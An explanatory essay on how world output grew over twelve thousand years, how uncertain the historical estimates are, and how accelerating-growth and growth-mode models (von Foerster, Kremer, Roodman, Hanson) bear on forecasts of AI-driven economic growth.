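# Past surges in economic growth, why people at the time misjudged them, and what this means for AI forecasts

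## World output over twelve thousand years and the argument drawn from it

Through most of history, the amount of goods and services people produced grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Economic growth has sped up sharply at least twice, first after people took up farming some ten or twelve thousand years ago, and again with the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Since about 1900, income per person in the richest countries has grown at a nearly constant pace, and the usual forecast for this century is that it will keep growing at that pace or slightly slower. Some economists and AI researchers instead expect a third speed-up once machines can do most of the work that people do, including research.

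Past surges bear on that dispute because there is little else to compare such a forecast with. Many well-informed people also misjudged earlier changes as they lived through them, expecting growth to continue as before or to stop. Whether this history should make a forecast of AI-driven growth more believable depends first on how reliable the history is, and the numbers behind it are much less certain than smooth charts make them look.

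### Measuring growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. The adjustment removes inflation and converts currencies at rates that equalize purchasing power, so a bowl of rice counts the same in every country. Most long series, including the world figures below, use 1990 "international dollars". GWP divided by population gives output per person, which economists also treat as average income.

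The growth rate is the yearly percentage change. For GWP, it is roughly the growth rate of population plus that of output per person. In the data series from *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), by David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, world output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Population contributed 1.2 points of that and output per person 2.5. The doubling time is how many years a quantity takes to double. When growth is slow, it is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years and one growing at 3.7% doubles in 19.

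A frontier economy is a country with the highest productivity in the world, so it cannot grow by copying richer ones. Poorer countries can grow much faster for a while by adopting what others have already invented, as Japan did, but they slow down as they catch up. Lasting growth in world income per person must therefore come from the frontier. Researchers usually use the United States as the frontier in modern data. For his longer series, Roodman uses France, where surviving records of wages and prices, including some for work on Chartres Cathedral, give good coverage from 1280.

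Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. It is faster than exponential when the rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling tends to take less time. The table shows two invented economies, both starting at 100. Economy A doubles every century, while each doubling in economy B takes half as long as the one before.

| Output | A gets there in year | A's growth rate | B gets there in year | B's growth rate |
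|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.7% | 100 | 0.7% |
| 400 | 200 | 0.7% | 150 | 1.4% |
| 800 | 300 | 0.7% | 175 | 2.8% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 0.7% | 187 | 5.7% |

For the first hundred years, nobody could tell the two apart. An observer in B around year 125 would find growth of about 1.4% and might reasonably project the same rate for the next century. Only a comparison between distant periods shows the difference, which is why people interested in it estimate output in the Stone Age.

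### Estimating output where nobody kept accounts

Official accounts of national output are recent even in rich countries. Most of Australia's standard series go back only to 1959 (freerangestats.info, *Long term economic growth rates*, 2026). For earlier dates, economists rely on reconstructions, especially those of Angus Maddison, an economic historian who spent much of his career estimating output country by country. His detailed work started at 1820. In an appendix to the OECD's *The World Economy*, he described an earlier set of his world figures, which went back to 1500, as "rough" and said their main purpose was to emphasise how dramatically growth accelerated afterwards. Later versions went back to 1 CE.

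For earlier dates, output is estimated by multiplying population by an assumed income. Roodman's companion essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) calculates the first entry in the series, for 10,000 BCE, from an inferred population of about 4 million and an inferred income of $400 per person per year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. The result is $1.6 billion a year.

The 4 million comes from the *Atlas of World Population History*, a 1978 book for general readers by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist, and Richard Jones. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane criticized their method in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He found that they worked backwards from the earliest census where they could. This can give good results. For England and Wales, other historians used counts of births and deaths to work back from the reliable census of 1841 to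 1541. Most of the world has no comparable records, and there McEvedy and Jones guessed how many people a given kind of economy could feed, or gave similar-looking countries identical growth rates. For Burma, the only evidence they list is a count of houses in 1783 and the colonial censuses from 1871, yet their figures begin in 400 BCE. They admitted that they had pulled some numbers out of the sky, though "not often."

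Geneticists can also infer past population sizes from the age of mutations in living people, and archaeologists can infer them from the density of bones, tools and pots. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, reviewed the main datasets and judged both methods too unreliable or too patchy to yield world totals over many millennia, which leaves educated guesswork. Newberry notes, for example, that McEvedy and Jones based their estimates for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of present-day gorillas.

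The $400 figure has more reasoning behind it, which the economist J. Bradford DeLong set out in a 1998 paper, reprinted as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). A preindustrial population with plenty of land and food roughly doubles every generation, or grows by about 2.5% a year, as European settlers in the Americas did. But from 5000 BCE to 1345, the world's population grew by only 0.07% a year. DeLong concludes that scarcity held it down, and that better techniques fed more people at much the same standard of living. Economists call this condition Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus. Skeletons support this conclusion. Adult men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 both before farming and today, and the farmers' teeth and bones show malnutrition and disease.

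One of DeLong's three series holds income flat before 1500, on the assumption that it was always close to subsistence. DeLong preferred to estimate ancient income from population growth, using a relation found in data from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, when average income was $1,165 higher for every extra percentage point of yearly population growth. Roodman objects that this relation comes from a period when people were escaping Malthusian conditions and may not hold for periods when they were not. The estimates also match poorly with the figures Maddison later published for the same dates. Between 1 and 1000 CE, DeLong's method gives a substantial rise in income, from $404 to $494, while Maddison's figures show a slight fall, from $467 to $453.

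For his own series, Roodman uses Maddison's income figures for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500 onwards, sets income at $400 in 10,000 BCE, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population. The rise from $400 to $467 over the ten millennia before 1 CE is therefore an interpolation, not evidence that anybody became better off.

### Fifteen and a half doublings

In Roodman's series, world output grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019. That is a roughly 46,000-fold increase, or about 15.5 doublings. The next table lists the doublings backward from 2019, assuming steady growth between the dates for which Roodman has estimates.

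| Period | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2019 | 1 | 19 |
| 1977 to 2000 | 1 | 23 |
| 1962 to 1977 | 1 | 15 |
| c. 1936 to 1962 | 1 | 26 |
| c. 1871 to 1936 | 2 | 32 to 33 |
| c. 1770 to 1871 | 1 | 100 |
| c. 1520 to 1770 | 1 | 250 |
| c. 1060 to 1520 | 1 | 460 |
| c. 145 BCE to 1060 CE | 1 | 1,200 |
| c. 4700 to 145 BCE | 5 | 500 to 1,300 |
| 10,000 to c. 4700 BCE | 0.5 | over 10,000 |

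World output clearly has not grown exponentially, since the first half-doubling took more than five thousand years and the most recent doubling took 19. The acceleration was uneven, though, because output grew more slowly in the first millennium CE than in the last centuries before it, and the shortest doubling on the list ended in 1977. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's figures, likewise finds that growth rates span five orders of magnitude and that twentieth-century growth fell well behind the earlier accelerating trend.

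### How large the errors may be

HYDE, a database of past population and land use, puts the error in its world population estimates at ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and about ±100% for 10,000 BCE. These ranges rest partly on its compilers' own judgement, and HYDE also gives a second set twice as wide.

Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap, with exceptions such as one author's figure for around 5000 BCE, which is eight times higher than the rest. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the sources copy one another. Newberry traces several well-known series to McEvedy and Jones, who themselves relied on work from decades earlier, and Guinnane remarks that their totals match previous ones largely by construction. Later corrections give a better idea of the possible errors. When Maddison revised McEvedy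 and Jones's figures using newer research, the estimate for Peru in the year 1000 doubled, and the one for the future territory of the United States in 1500 rose by 125%.

Errors of this size have little effect on the total count, since halving or doubling the estimate of output in 10,000 BCE changes the number of doublings since then by only one out of fifteen. But they rule out precise statements about when growth picked up before 1500. With Roodman's figure of 168 million people in 1 CE, population grew by 0.037% a year over the preceding ten thousand years and by 0.064% a year over the following fifteen centuries, which looks like a clear speed-up. If the figure is raised by half, to 252 million, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and there is no speed-up.

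McEvedy and Jones also did not choose their figure for 1 CE on evidence alone. Guinnane reports that they defended it by saying it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they took to describe human population. A curve fitted to their data will therefore partly reproduce the one they assumed.

The assumption about income works in the same direction. If a series gives everyone before 1500 about the same income, its output can grow only about as fast as population, whatever happened to living standards. Slow early growth is then partly built into the series. Newberry rejects DeLong's constant-income series because it assumes most of the answer. Roodman's interpolation has a similar flaw, which Roodman points out. Income in that series follows population, so it falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the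 Black Death killed so many people there. Constant or interpolated estimates can therefore miss booms and declines that lasted for centuries.

The assumption can be only so wrong, because people cannot live for long below subsistence, and even in western Europe Maddison's estimate for 1820, $1,232 a head, is only about three times the $400 floor. The economic historian Gregory Clark doubts that incomes rose even that much. He argues in *The Logic of the Malthusian* that average living standards in the farming economies of 1800 were, if anything, worse than those of remote ancestors. So estimates of early income could be off by a factor of two or three, which would change the count of doublings by about one.

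Estimates for the modern period have a different problem, because price adjustments compare the cost of the same goods at different dates and cannot properly account for goods that did not exist at the earlier date. DeLong estimates that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods unknown in 1800, and therefore multiplies growth since then by an extra factor of four, a step DeLong calls somewhat arbitrary. Roodman leaves the adjustment out because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and nobody has measured by how much. If DeLong is right, the usual series understates the industrial speed-up, missing two doublings of output since 1800.

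Research on the better-documented countries continues. The Maddison Project at the University of Groningen updates Maddison's estimates, and its 2023 release was still the latest in June 2026. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024) covers 169 countries up to 2022. Its main change is to the benchmarks, the years in which researchers compare price levels across countries to estimate how rich each was relative to the others. The accompanying paper, *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024), tests several benchmarks and keeps the old one of 1990. It adds one for 2011, which it applies to the years after 1990, and a new comparison of American and British incomes in 1909. According to the University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project*, the release also has income estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the Industrial Revolution.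 These updates do little to improve estimates of total world output in ancient times. Roodman found no such totals in an earlier release, and Newberry found no reliable way to compute them from that release's regional figures.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel gives the harshest verdict on the data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020). Garfinkel traced one widely used set of population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, which Roodman's series also uses, to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. Garfinkel calls most premodern growth data "extremely unreliable" and thinks the only certainty is that growth rose over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman disagrees with much of the essay but concedes in a reply that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may yield no more insight than verbal debate.

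### Two waves and a steady frontier

A growth wave is a lasting rise in the economy's growth rate to far above that of the preceding era. Farming brought the first one. Newberry puts typical population growth at about zero for hunter-gatherers and 0.1% a year between the first farms and 1750. The evidence for this rise does not come only from McEvedy and Jones. Archaeologists have found signs that birth rates rose sharply where farming arrived, and one genetic study estimates that population grew five times as fast as in earlier hunter-gatherer expansions. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that farming came to dominate the world economy around 5000 BCE. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he estimates that output then doubled about every 900 years.

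The farming wave produced more people, but their skeletons suggest they were shorter and worse fed than their ancestors. Population growth therefore sped up twice, while growth in output per person sped up only once. Growth in total output, the quantity at issue in most AI forecasts, also sped up twice, though the first surge is less certain than the second.

The industrial wave changed both. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, a short survey from November 2026, gives growth of 0.01% a year before the Industrial Revolution, 0.1% from around 1750, 1% from around 1870 and 2% in modern times. So even what looks like the sharpest break in economic history took well over a century to reach full speed, and many countries joined it only much later or hardly at all. Economists have much more detailed estimates for England, which matter for judging what people there could have known. World population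 growth also rose, to a peak of 2.1% a year in 1968. The rate has since halved, as people grew richer and chose to have fewer children.

Growth in the leading economies then settled. According to Halperin, output per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, with a temporary dip in the Great Depression. Electricity, cars, computers and the web made no lasting difference to that rate. Roodman's data show a slightly lower average of 1.7% since 1820. Halperin also says that world output now doubles about every 35 years, which is what 2% growth implies. In Roodman's data, total world output doubled in 19 years because population was also growing and countries such as China were catching up.

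This steadiness is the main support for the ordinary forecast. Population growth is slowing, catch-up growth must end at some point, and growth at the frontier has stayed at 2% through one great invention after another. Roodman considers this view reasonable and says it implies world growth of 2.5% a year or less. Economists who rely on the last 150 years will find a forecast of 10% or 30% absurd, though those years may look unusual to someone who considers the full twelve thousand.

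### The argument

Writers who take the prospect of much faster growth seriously often draw on this history, and their reasoning comes down to three steps.

1. *The growth of world output has changed greatly before.* The industrial speed-up is beyond dispute, and the farming one is likely. It is much less clear whether the two belong to a single continuous acceleration. Holden Karnofsky, who has built a well-known case about AI partly on that idea, calls the data a reasonable though ambiguous fit in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. The answer affects what one should expect next, and the sections on models in which growth speeds up continuously and on models in which it jumps between eras test this step.

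2. *People at the time judged by the growth of their own era, and so missed the change.* Roodman writes that both revolutions were "hardly foreseen". For farming nobody can check, since no one left a forecast. The sections on economists during the Industrial Revolution and on twentieth-century forecasts test the claim where written predictions survive, including predictions of too much growth. The section after them asks why people take the growth of their own time as the standard, and whether that is always a mistake.

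3. *The strangeness of a forecast is therefore weak evidence against it.* A forecast of a real break in growth would sound strange to people who had known only the old rate, and so would a foolish one. Strangeness alone does little to tell them apart. This step gives no positive reason to expect a break, and it would protect a forecast of collapse just as well. The section on what economists and AI researchers now predict supplies the forecasts to which the step applies, and the one on how much the past should change a judgement about AI tests whether the inference holds. The section on how a new wave would show up in the data looks for better evidence than strangeness.

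## Models in which growth speeds up continuously

If the farming and industrial surges were parts of one long acceleration, something must have made the economy grow faster as it got bigger. Most models explain this with a feedback loop. Higher output can feed more people and pay for more of them to experiment, study and invent. More people working on problems have more ideas, and better ideas raise what the same land, tools and workers can produce. The extra output then supports still more people and research.

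Growth speeds up in these models because of an unusual property of ideas. A feedback loop alone would not be enough. Savings in a bank, for example, earn interest on past interest, but at a fixed rate they only grow exponentially.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can copy its design without leaving less of it for the inventor. Economists call goods like the design non-rival. A single discovery can raise productivity everywhere, and it costs no more to make in a world of a billion people than in a world of a million.

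Roodman illustrates this with a small invented economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over each generation, people reinvest enough to increase every input by the economy's annual output at the start of that generation. In the first generation, every input therefore goes from 1 to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, because it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology lets the same workers and machines produce twice as much, so output doubles again. The table extends the example by one generation and adds the same economy with technology fixed at 1.

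| Generation | Each input, including technology | Output | Output with technology stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

With technology stuck, output doubles in every generation, which is exponential growth. With technology growing, output rises fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold.

Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, still a staple of economics courses, includes technology but avoids this result. Part of output is invested in new capital, while the workforce and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Capital alone cannot keep growth accelerating, because each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. Capital and output therefore settle at a constant growth rate, determined by how fast the workforce and technology grow.

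Solow's model assumes a fixed rate of technical progress without explaining what determines it, which nobody could yet do. The resulting steady growth matched the record of industrial countries. But this assumption implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast it invents, although richer societies spend more on research. Roodman objects that the model produces steady growth only because Solow assumed steady technical progress. When output affects every input, including technology, constant growth almost never occurs, and the economy either dwindles or accelerates without limit.

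Growth can speed up continuously even if ideas become harder to find. Roodman's calculations from American data for 1930 to 2015 imply that each time technology doubles, a given amount of research spending adds only about an eighth as much to it as before. In his main illustrative economy, growth would still accelerate unless that fraction fell below about one five-hundredth. This result depends on higher output leading to more people as well as more machines and research, a condition that later stopped holding.

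### Why the curve reaches infinity

The simplest mathematical version drops the separate inputs and lets output determine its own growth:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is output, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential. If B is negative, growth slows as the economy expands. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

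Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^B as long. When B is 1, every doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the faster of the two invented economies in the previous section. Infinitely many doublings of that economy would take 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 years. For any B above zero, the doubling times also shrink and have a finite sum, so output in the model becomes infinite in a finite time. With a B of 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the last, and infinitely many of them take about 3.2 times as long as the first.

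Calculus gives the exact date. The growth rate is the yearly change in output, dY/dt, divided by Y, so dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B). Now take the quantity X = Y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. By the chain rule, dX/dt = −B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt = −sB. X therefore falls by the same amount every year, like the water in a tank that drains at a steady rate, and it must reach zero. Since Y = X^(−1/B), output becomes infinite at that moment. If output starts at Y₀, this happens after Y₀^(−B) / (sB) years. The growth rate at the start is s × Y₀^B, so the formula simplifies to:

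years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Roodman's preferred estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55, so a tenfold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.55, or about 3.5. The next table shows this for an economy that starts with growth of 0.1% a year.

| Output | Growth rate per year | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,818 |
| 10 | 0.35% | 512 |
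| 100 | 1.3% | 144 |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 41 |
| 10,000 | 16% | 11 |

The economy spends 1,300 of its 1,818 years on the first tenfold increase.

### A doomsday date for world population

The equation became famous through a forecast of population rather than output. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that populations of creatures that communicate need not follow the usual biological model, in which growth slows as a population fills its surroundings, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle. People can form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at protecting itself from nature and improving its living conditions. Its growth rate could then rise with its size.

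They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1, so each doubling takes roughly half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the curve implied a doubling time of five years in 2016 and half a year by late 2025.

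The fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, and the choice of Friday, 13 November 2026 was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

How seriously the three meant the forecast is still in dispute. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population in check. The forecast was conditional on growth continuing as before, but von Foerster and his colleagues told people not to wait for an outside limit and recommended cutting the average family to just over two children. They dismissed the fear of famine, arguing that technology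 had always kept up with population, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death."

They were also confident in the curve. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put the error in 1960 at about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. These errors measure only how closely each period's data fix the date if the curve is right, not whether growth will keep following it. The curve also fails when extended into the past. As the three noted with some amusement, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

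### From a curve to a mechanism

Von Foerster's group fit the population data well but had only a loose explanation, based on cooperation. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) gave an economic explanation that combined two assumptions. The first is that the world was Malthusian, so better technology led to more people at the same income. If land's share of output is a third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

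The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Twice as many people then make twice as many inventions, and because ideas are non-rival, everyone can use them all. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population. Population growth follows technology, so the growth rate of population is also proportional to population. Together, the assumptions about invention and food give the growth equation with B equal to 1.

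To test it, Kremer compared the level of world population with its later growth rate, using estimates from one million BCE to 1990. If technology advanced independently of population, the two should be unrelated. Instead, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Kremer's estimate of B from the data was 1.03, or 1.22 with data only up to 1960. The early figures are weak, but he argued that any preconceptions their compilers had would tend to hide an acceleration, because they pictured population levelling off for long periods between major inventions.

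Kremer's other test compares regions, so it does not depend on the shape of a world curve. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and largely cut off several regions from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, which presumably began with more inhabitants, should have developed faster. Kremer compared how developed the regions were around 1500, when European voyages restored contact.

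| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | No boomerangs, bone tools or stone tools with handles |
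| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | The last inhabitants had died out |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. That is suggestive, but four regions is a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model fits population densities less well. When Kremer set it to reproduce the density of the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the estimated density of the Americas.

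### Random shocks and a date of 2047

Smooth curves leave out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects can last for centuries. Roodman therefore added random shocks to the growth equation and applied it to output instead of population. The model produces many possible histories from the same starting output in 10,000 BCE. In one simulation, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still has not exploded by 5000 CE. The actual record mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths.

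The resulting B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This agrees with *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), whose curve for world output between 1 and 1973 CE is equivalent to a B of 0.5. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because long output series share much of their early data. Estimates of B also depend on the method used. For population alone, Roodman gets a B about half as large as Kremer's.

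Starting from 2019, Roodman's model with randomness gives a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years, for the economy to become infinite, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that this never happens. He had hoped that adding randomness would make an infinite economy possible but not nearly certain. The 1 in 10^69 figure covers only the randomness within the model. It leaves out the chance that the equation stops describing the economy, which is by far the more likely reason it would stay finite.

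Errors in the ancient data hardly change the projected date of the explosion. Varying the early figures within their estimated margins moves it only between 2043 and 2050. Different choices about which years to include give dates from 2041 to 2060. Recent data have a larger effect. When Roodman ends the series in 2000, the median date is 2031, so the next 19 years of observations delayed it by 16 years. With DeLong's estimates of output up to 2000, the date was 2022.

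The delay occurs because the world economy is growing too slowly for its size. An explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019, according to the formula for the years left. Actual growth averaged 3.7% between 2000 and 2019. Restarting the equation from that rate would put the explosion around 2068, and restarting it from the 2% growth typical of income at the frontier would put it around 2110.

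### Testing the model against what came next

A model fitted to all of history can make almost any period look normal, because the fit already includes data from that period. Roodman therefore tested the model on each date using only earlier data. For 1820, he fitted it to data up to 1700, simulated many paths forward and checked where actual output fell among them. He repeated this for other dates from 1600 to 2019.

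Output in 1820 was higher than on 95% of the simulated paths. One result in twenty should be that high, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model's predictions for those dates already took the earlier surge into account. If the model were right, output would be above the 90th percentile on three given dates in a row only about one time in a thousand. Since 1990, output has instead been unexpectedly low four times in a row.

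Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied. These findings weaken the case for a single continuous acceleration and give some support to those, such as Robin Hanson, who divide history into separate eras. The long curve fits well overall partly because it runs between the nineteenth-century surge, which was faster than the curve, and the slower growth that came later.

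### What changed in the 1960s

Writers disagree about when population growth departed from the formula. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* puts the start of the divergence soon after 1960. In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), the divergence is evident from the late 1970s, while Shendruk finds that the formula held until the 1990s. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still found no clear deviation, but only by moving the date at which the formula reaches infinity to a later year.

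Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate growth from population size. The next table compares the 1960 curve with the population figures Kremer used.

| Decade | Actual growth per year | Growth on the curve | Actual population at the end (billions) | Population on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 3.69 | 3.28 |
| 1970 to 1980 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.45 | 3.97 |
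| 1980 to 1990 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 5.33 | 5.03 |

Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s and was clearly slower than the forecast by the 1980s. But population had started the period above the forecast, so the total did not drop below it until the 1990s. Someone who checked only total population would have thought the forecast was doing well for about thirty years after its mechanism had begun to fail.

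The mechanism failed because richer people had fewer children. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Kremer's fuller model allows for this. There is a limit to how fast population can grow, so once technology improves fast enough, population no longer keeps up and income per person rises. At low incomes, this helps more children survive. At higher incomes, parents' time becomes more valuable and they invest more in each child's education, so they have fewer children. Kremer notes that rising income, not war or disease, pushed population growth below its old trend. However, he published his model after the slowdown, so it explains the change only in hindsight.

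The feedback loop weakens considerably once extra output no longer produces extra people. In Roodman's illustrative economy, growth accelerated as long as each doubling of technology left research at least one five-hundredth as productive as before. If population instead grows independently of output, the same equations raise that minimum to about a third. The estimate from American data is an eighth, which is below that minimum, so the economy settles into steady growth at a rate that depends on how fast population grows.

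The economist Charles Jones developed this kind of explanation. If ideas become harder to find, more and more researchers are needed just to keep technology improving at a constant rate. Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) also shows that a growth model can reproduce both the thousands of years in which living standards hardly rose and the dramatic increase that followed. Accelerating growth in the past can therefore be consistent with steady growth today.

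Roodman is not fully persuaded, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. If population growth drives technology, income growth should have slowed. One reply, suggested by Kremer's work, is that countries use one another's ideas. Belgium is rich because it can use technology from around the world, not because Belgians invented most of it. The population that matters is therefore the world's, or at least that of all the countries doing research. This greatly weakens the objection, but it does not explain why American income growth stayed so steady.

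The fall in births after the 1960s cannot fully explain why growth stopped accelerating, because income per person in the United States had already been growing at a nearly constant rate for about a century. World output continued to accelerate into the 1960s partly because population was booming and poorer countries were catching up, and neither could speed up growth at the frontier indefinitely. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the end of the acceleration to slower population growth and suggests that AI could restart the feedback loop by turning money into researchers.

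### Whether an impossible prediction refutes a model

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must eventually fail. Critics saw this as a reason to distrust the whole approach. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* lists their complaints about the 1960 curve, which included its outlandish forecast, the lack of a supporting model and a "suspicious simplicity." Demographers largely set the curve aside once population diverged from it.

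Others regard infinity as a sign that a model has reached the limit of its range. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that population and economic indices both extrapolated to infinity around 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted the date as a transition to qualitatively different behaviour, which may already have begun. Similarly, classical mechanics fails near the speed of light but still works well at everyday speeds.

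Roodman takes a similar view and notes that his equation leaves out the time new technology takes to spread, limits on energy and natural resources, and changes in people's behaviour when circumstances change. When he added resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output shot upward and then collapsed. A model of accelerating growth therefore need not predict infinite output, so the infinity in the simpler version is not enough reason to reject all such models.

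This reply works as a defence of the models' account of the past, but it is much less helpful for forecasting, because a forecaster has to know in advance where the range ends. The population curve failed at a growth rate of about 2% a year, because families became richer and had fewer children. This happened decades before the curve approached infinity, where crowding or hunger would have stopped growth, and it could not have been predicted from the curve itself. World output could leave its own curve for equally ordinary reasons, and the low figures since 1990 suggest that it already has.

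The defence also makes the models harder to prove wrong. Roodman reads their tendency to explode as a sign of instability, which could mean a surge, a collapse or some mixture of the two. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) accepts the accelerating curve for the past but replaces the infinity with a peak in population around 2030, followed by decline. If a surge, a collapse and a gentle peak would all confirm that a transition was due, the curve is little help in predicting which will happen.

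The feedback loop is easier to test than the curve because it depends on specific links. Extra output has to lead to more research, by more people or by other means, and the additional ideas have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ones. In Jones's account, even steady growth requires a growing number of researchers, so if population stops growing and nothing takes its place, growth should eventually slow. The historical trend alone doesn't show either that growth will keep accelerating or that it will stay at 2% for another century.

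## Models in which growth jumps between eras

A modeller can give each period its own growth rate instead of fitting one curve to the whole record. Robin Hanson describes history as a sequence of growth modes, eras in which output grows at a roughly constant rate. Growth speeds up only when a much faster mode takes over. Long stretches of steady growth are therefore normal in his model, whereas they fit poorly with continuous acceleration.

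### How a faster mode takes over

In the simplest version of the model, transitions occur because total output is the sum of sectors that grow at different rates. Suppose an economy has an old sector that produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, and a new one that produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. After 75 years, the new sector still makes up only 3% of output, and the total is barely higher than it would have been without it. After about 150 years, the two sectors are roughly the same size, and soon afterward the whole economy grows at nearly the new sector's rate.

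Hanson applied this idea to DeLong's estimates of world output up to 2000. For dates before 10,000 BCE, he substituted newer population figures of about ten thousand people around two million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. A sum of four exponential terms matched the 54 data points with an average error of 1.8%. But one of the terms, which doubled every 58 years, didn't correspond to any recognisable way of life. It seemed to be needed only because simple addition otherwise made the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

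Hanson therefore tried a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, which can make a transition sharp or gradual:

output = (X^a + Y^a)^(1/a)

X is the contribution of the old mode, Y is that of the new one, and a is the substitution parameter. When a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When a is large, output stays close to the larger of the two contributions, so growth switches abruptly once the new mode contributes more than the old one. When a is below 1, the two modes complement each other and the transition is more gradual. With this formula, three modes fit the data about as well as four added terms, with an average error of 1.7%. The table gives both versions and counts the doublings of output that each mode added to what the earlier modes would have produced alone.

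| Era | Doubling time, four added terms | Doublings of output | Doubling time, three modes | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 8.7 | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 7.5 | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 3.2 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | over 6.3 | 6.3 years | over 9.2 |

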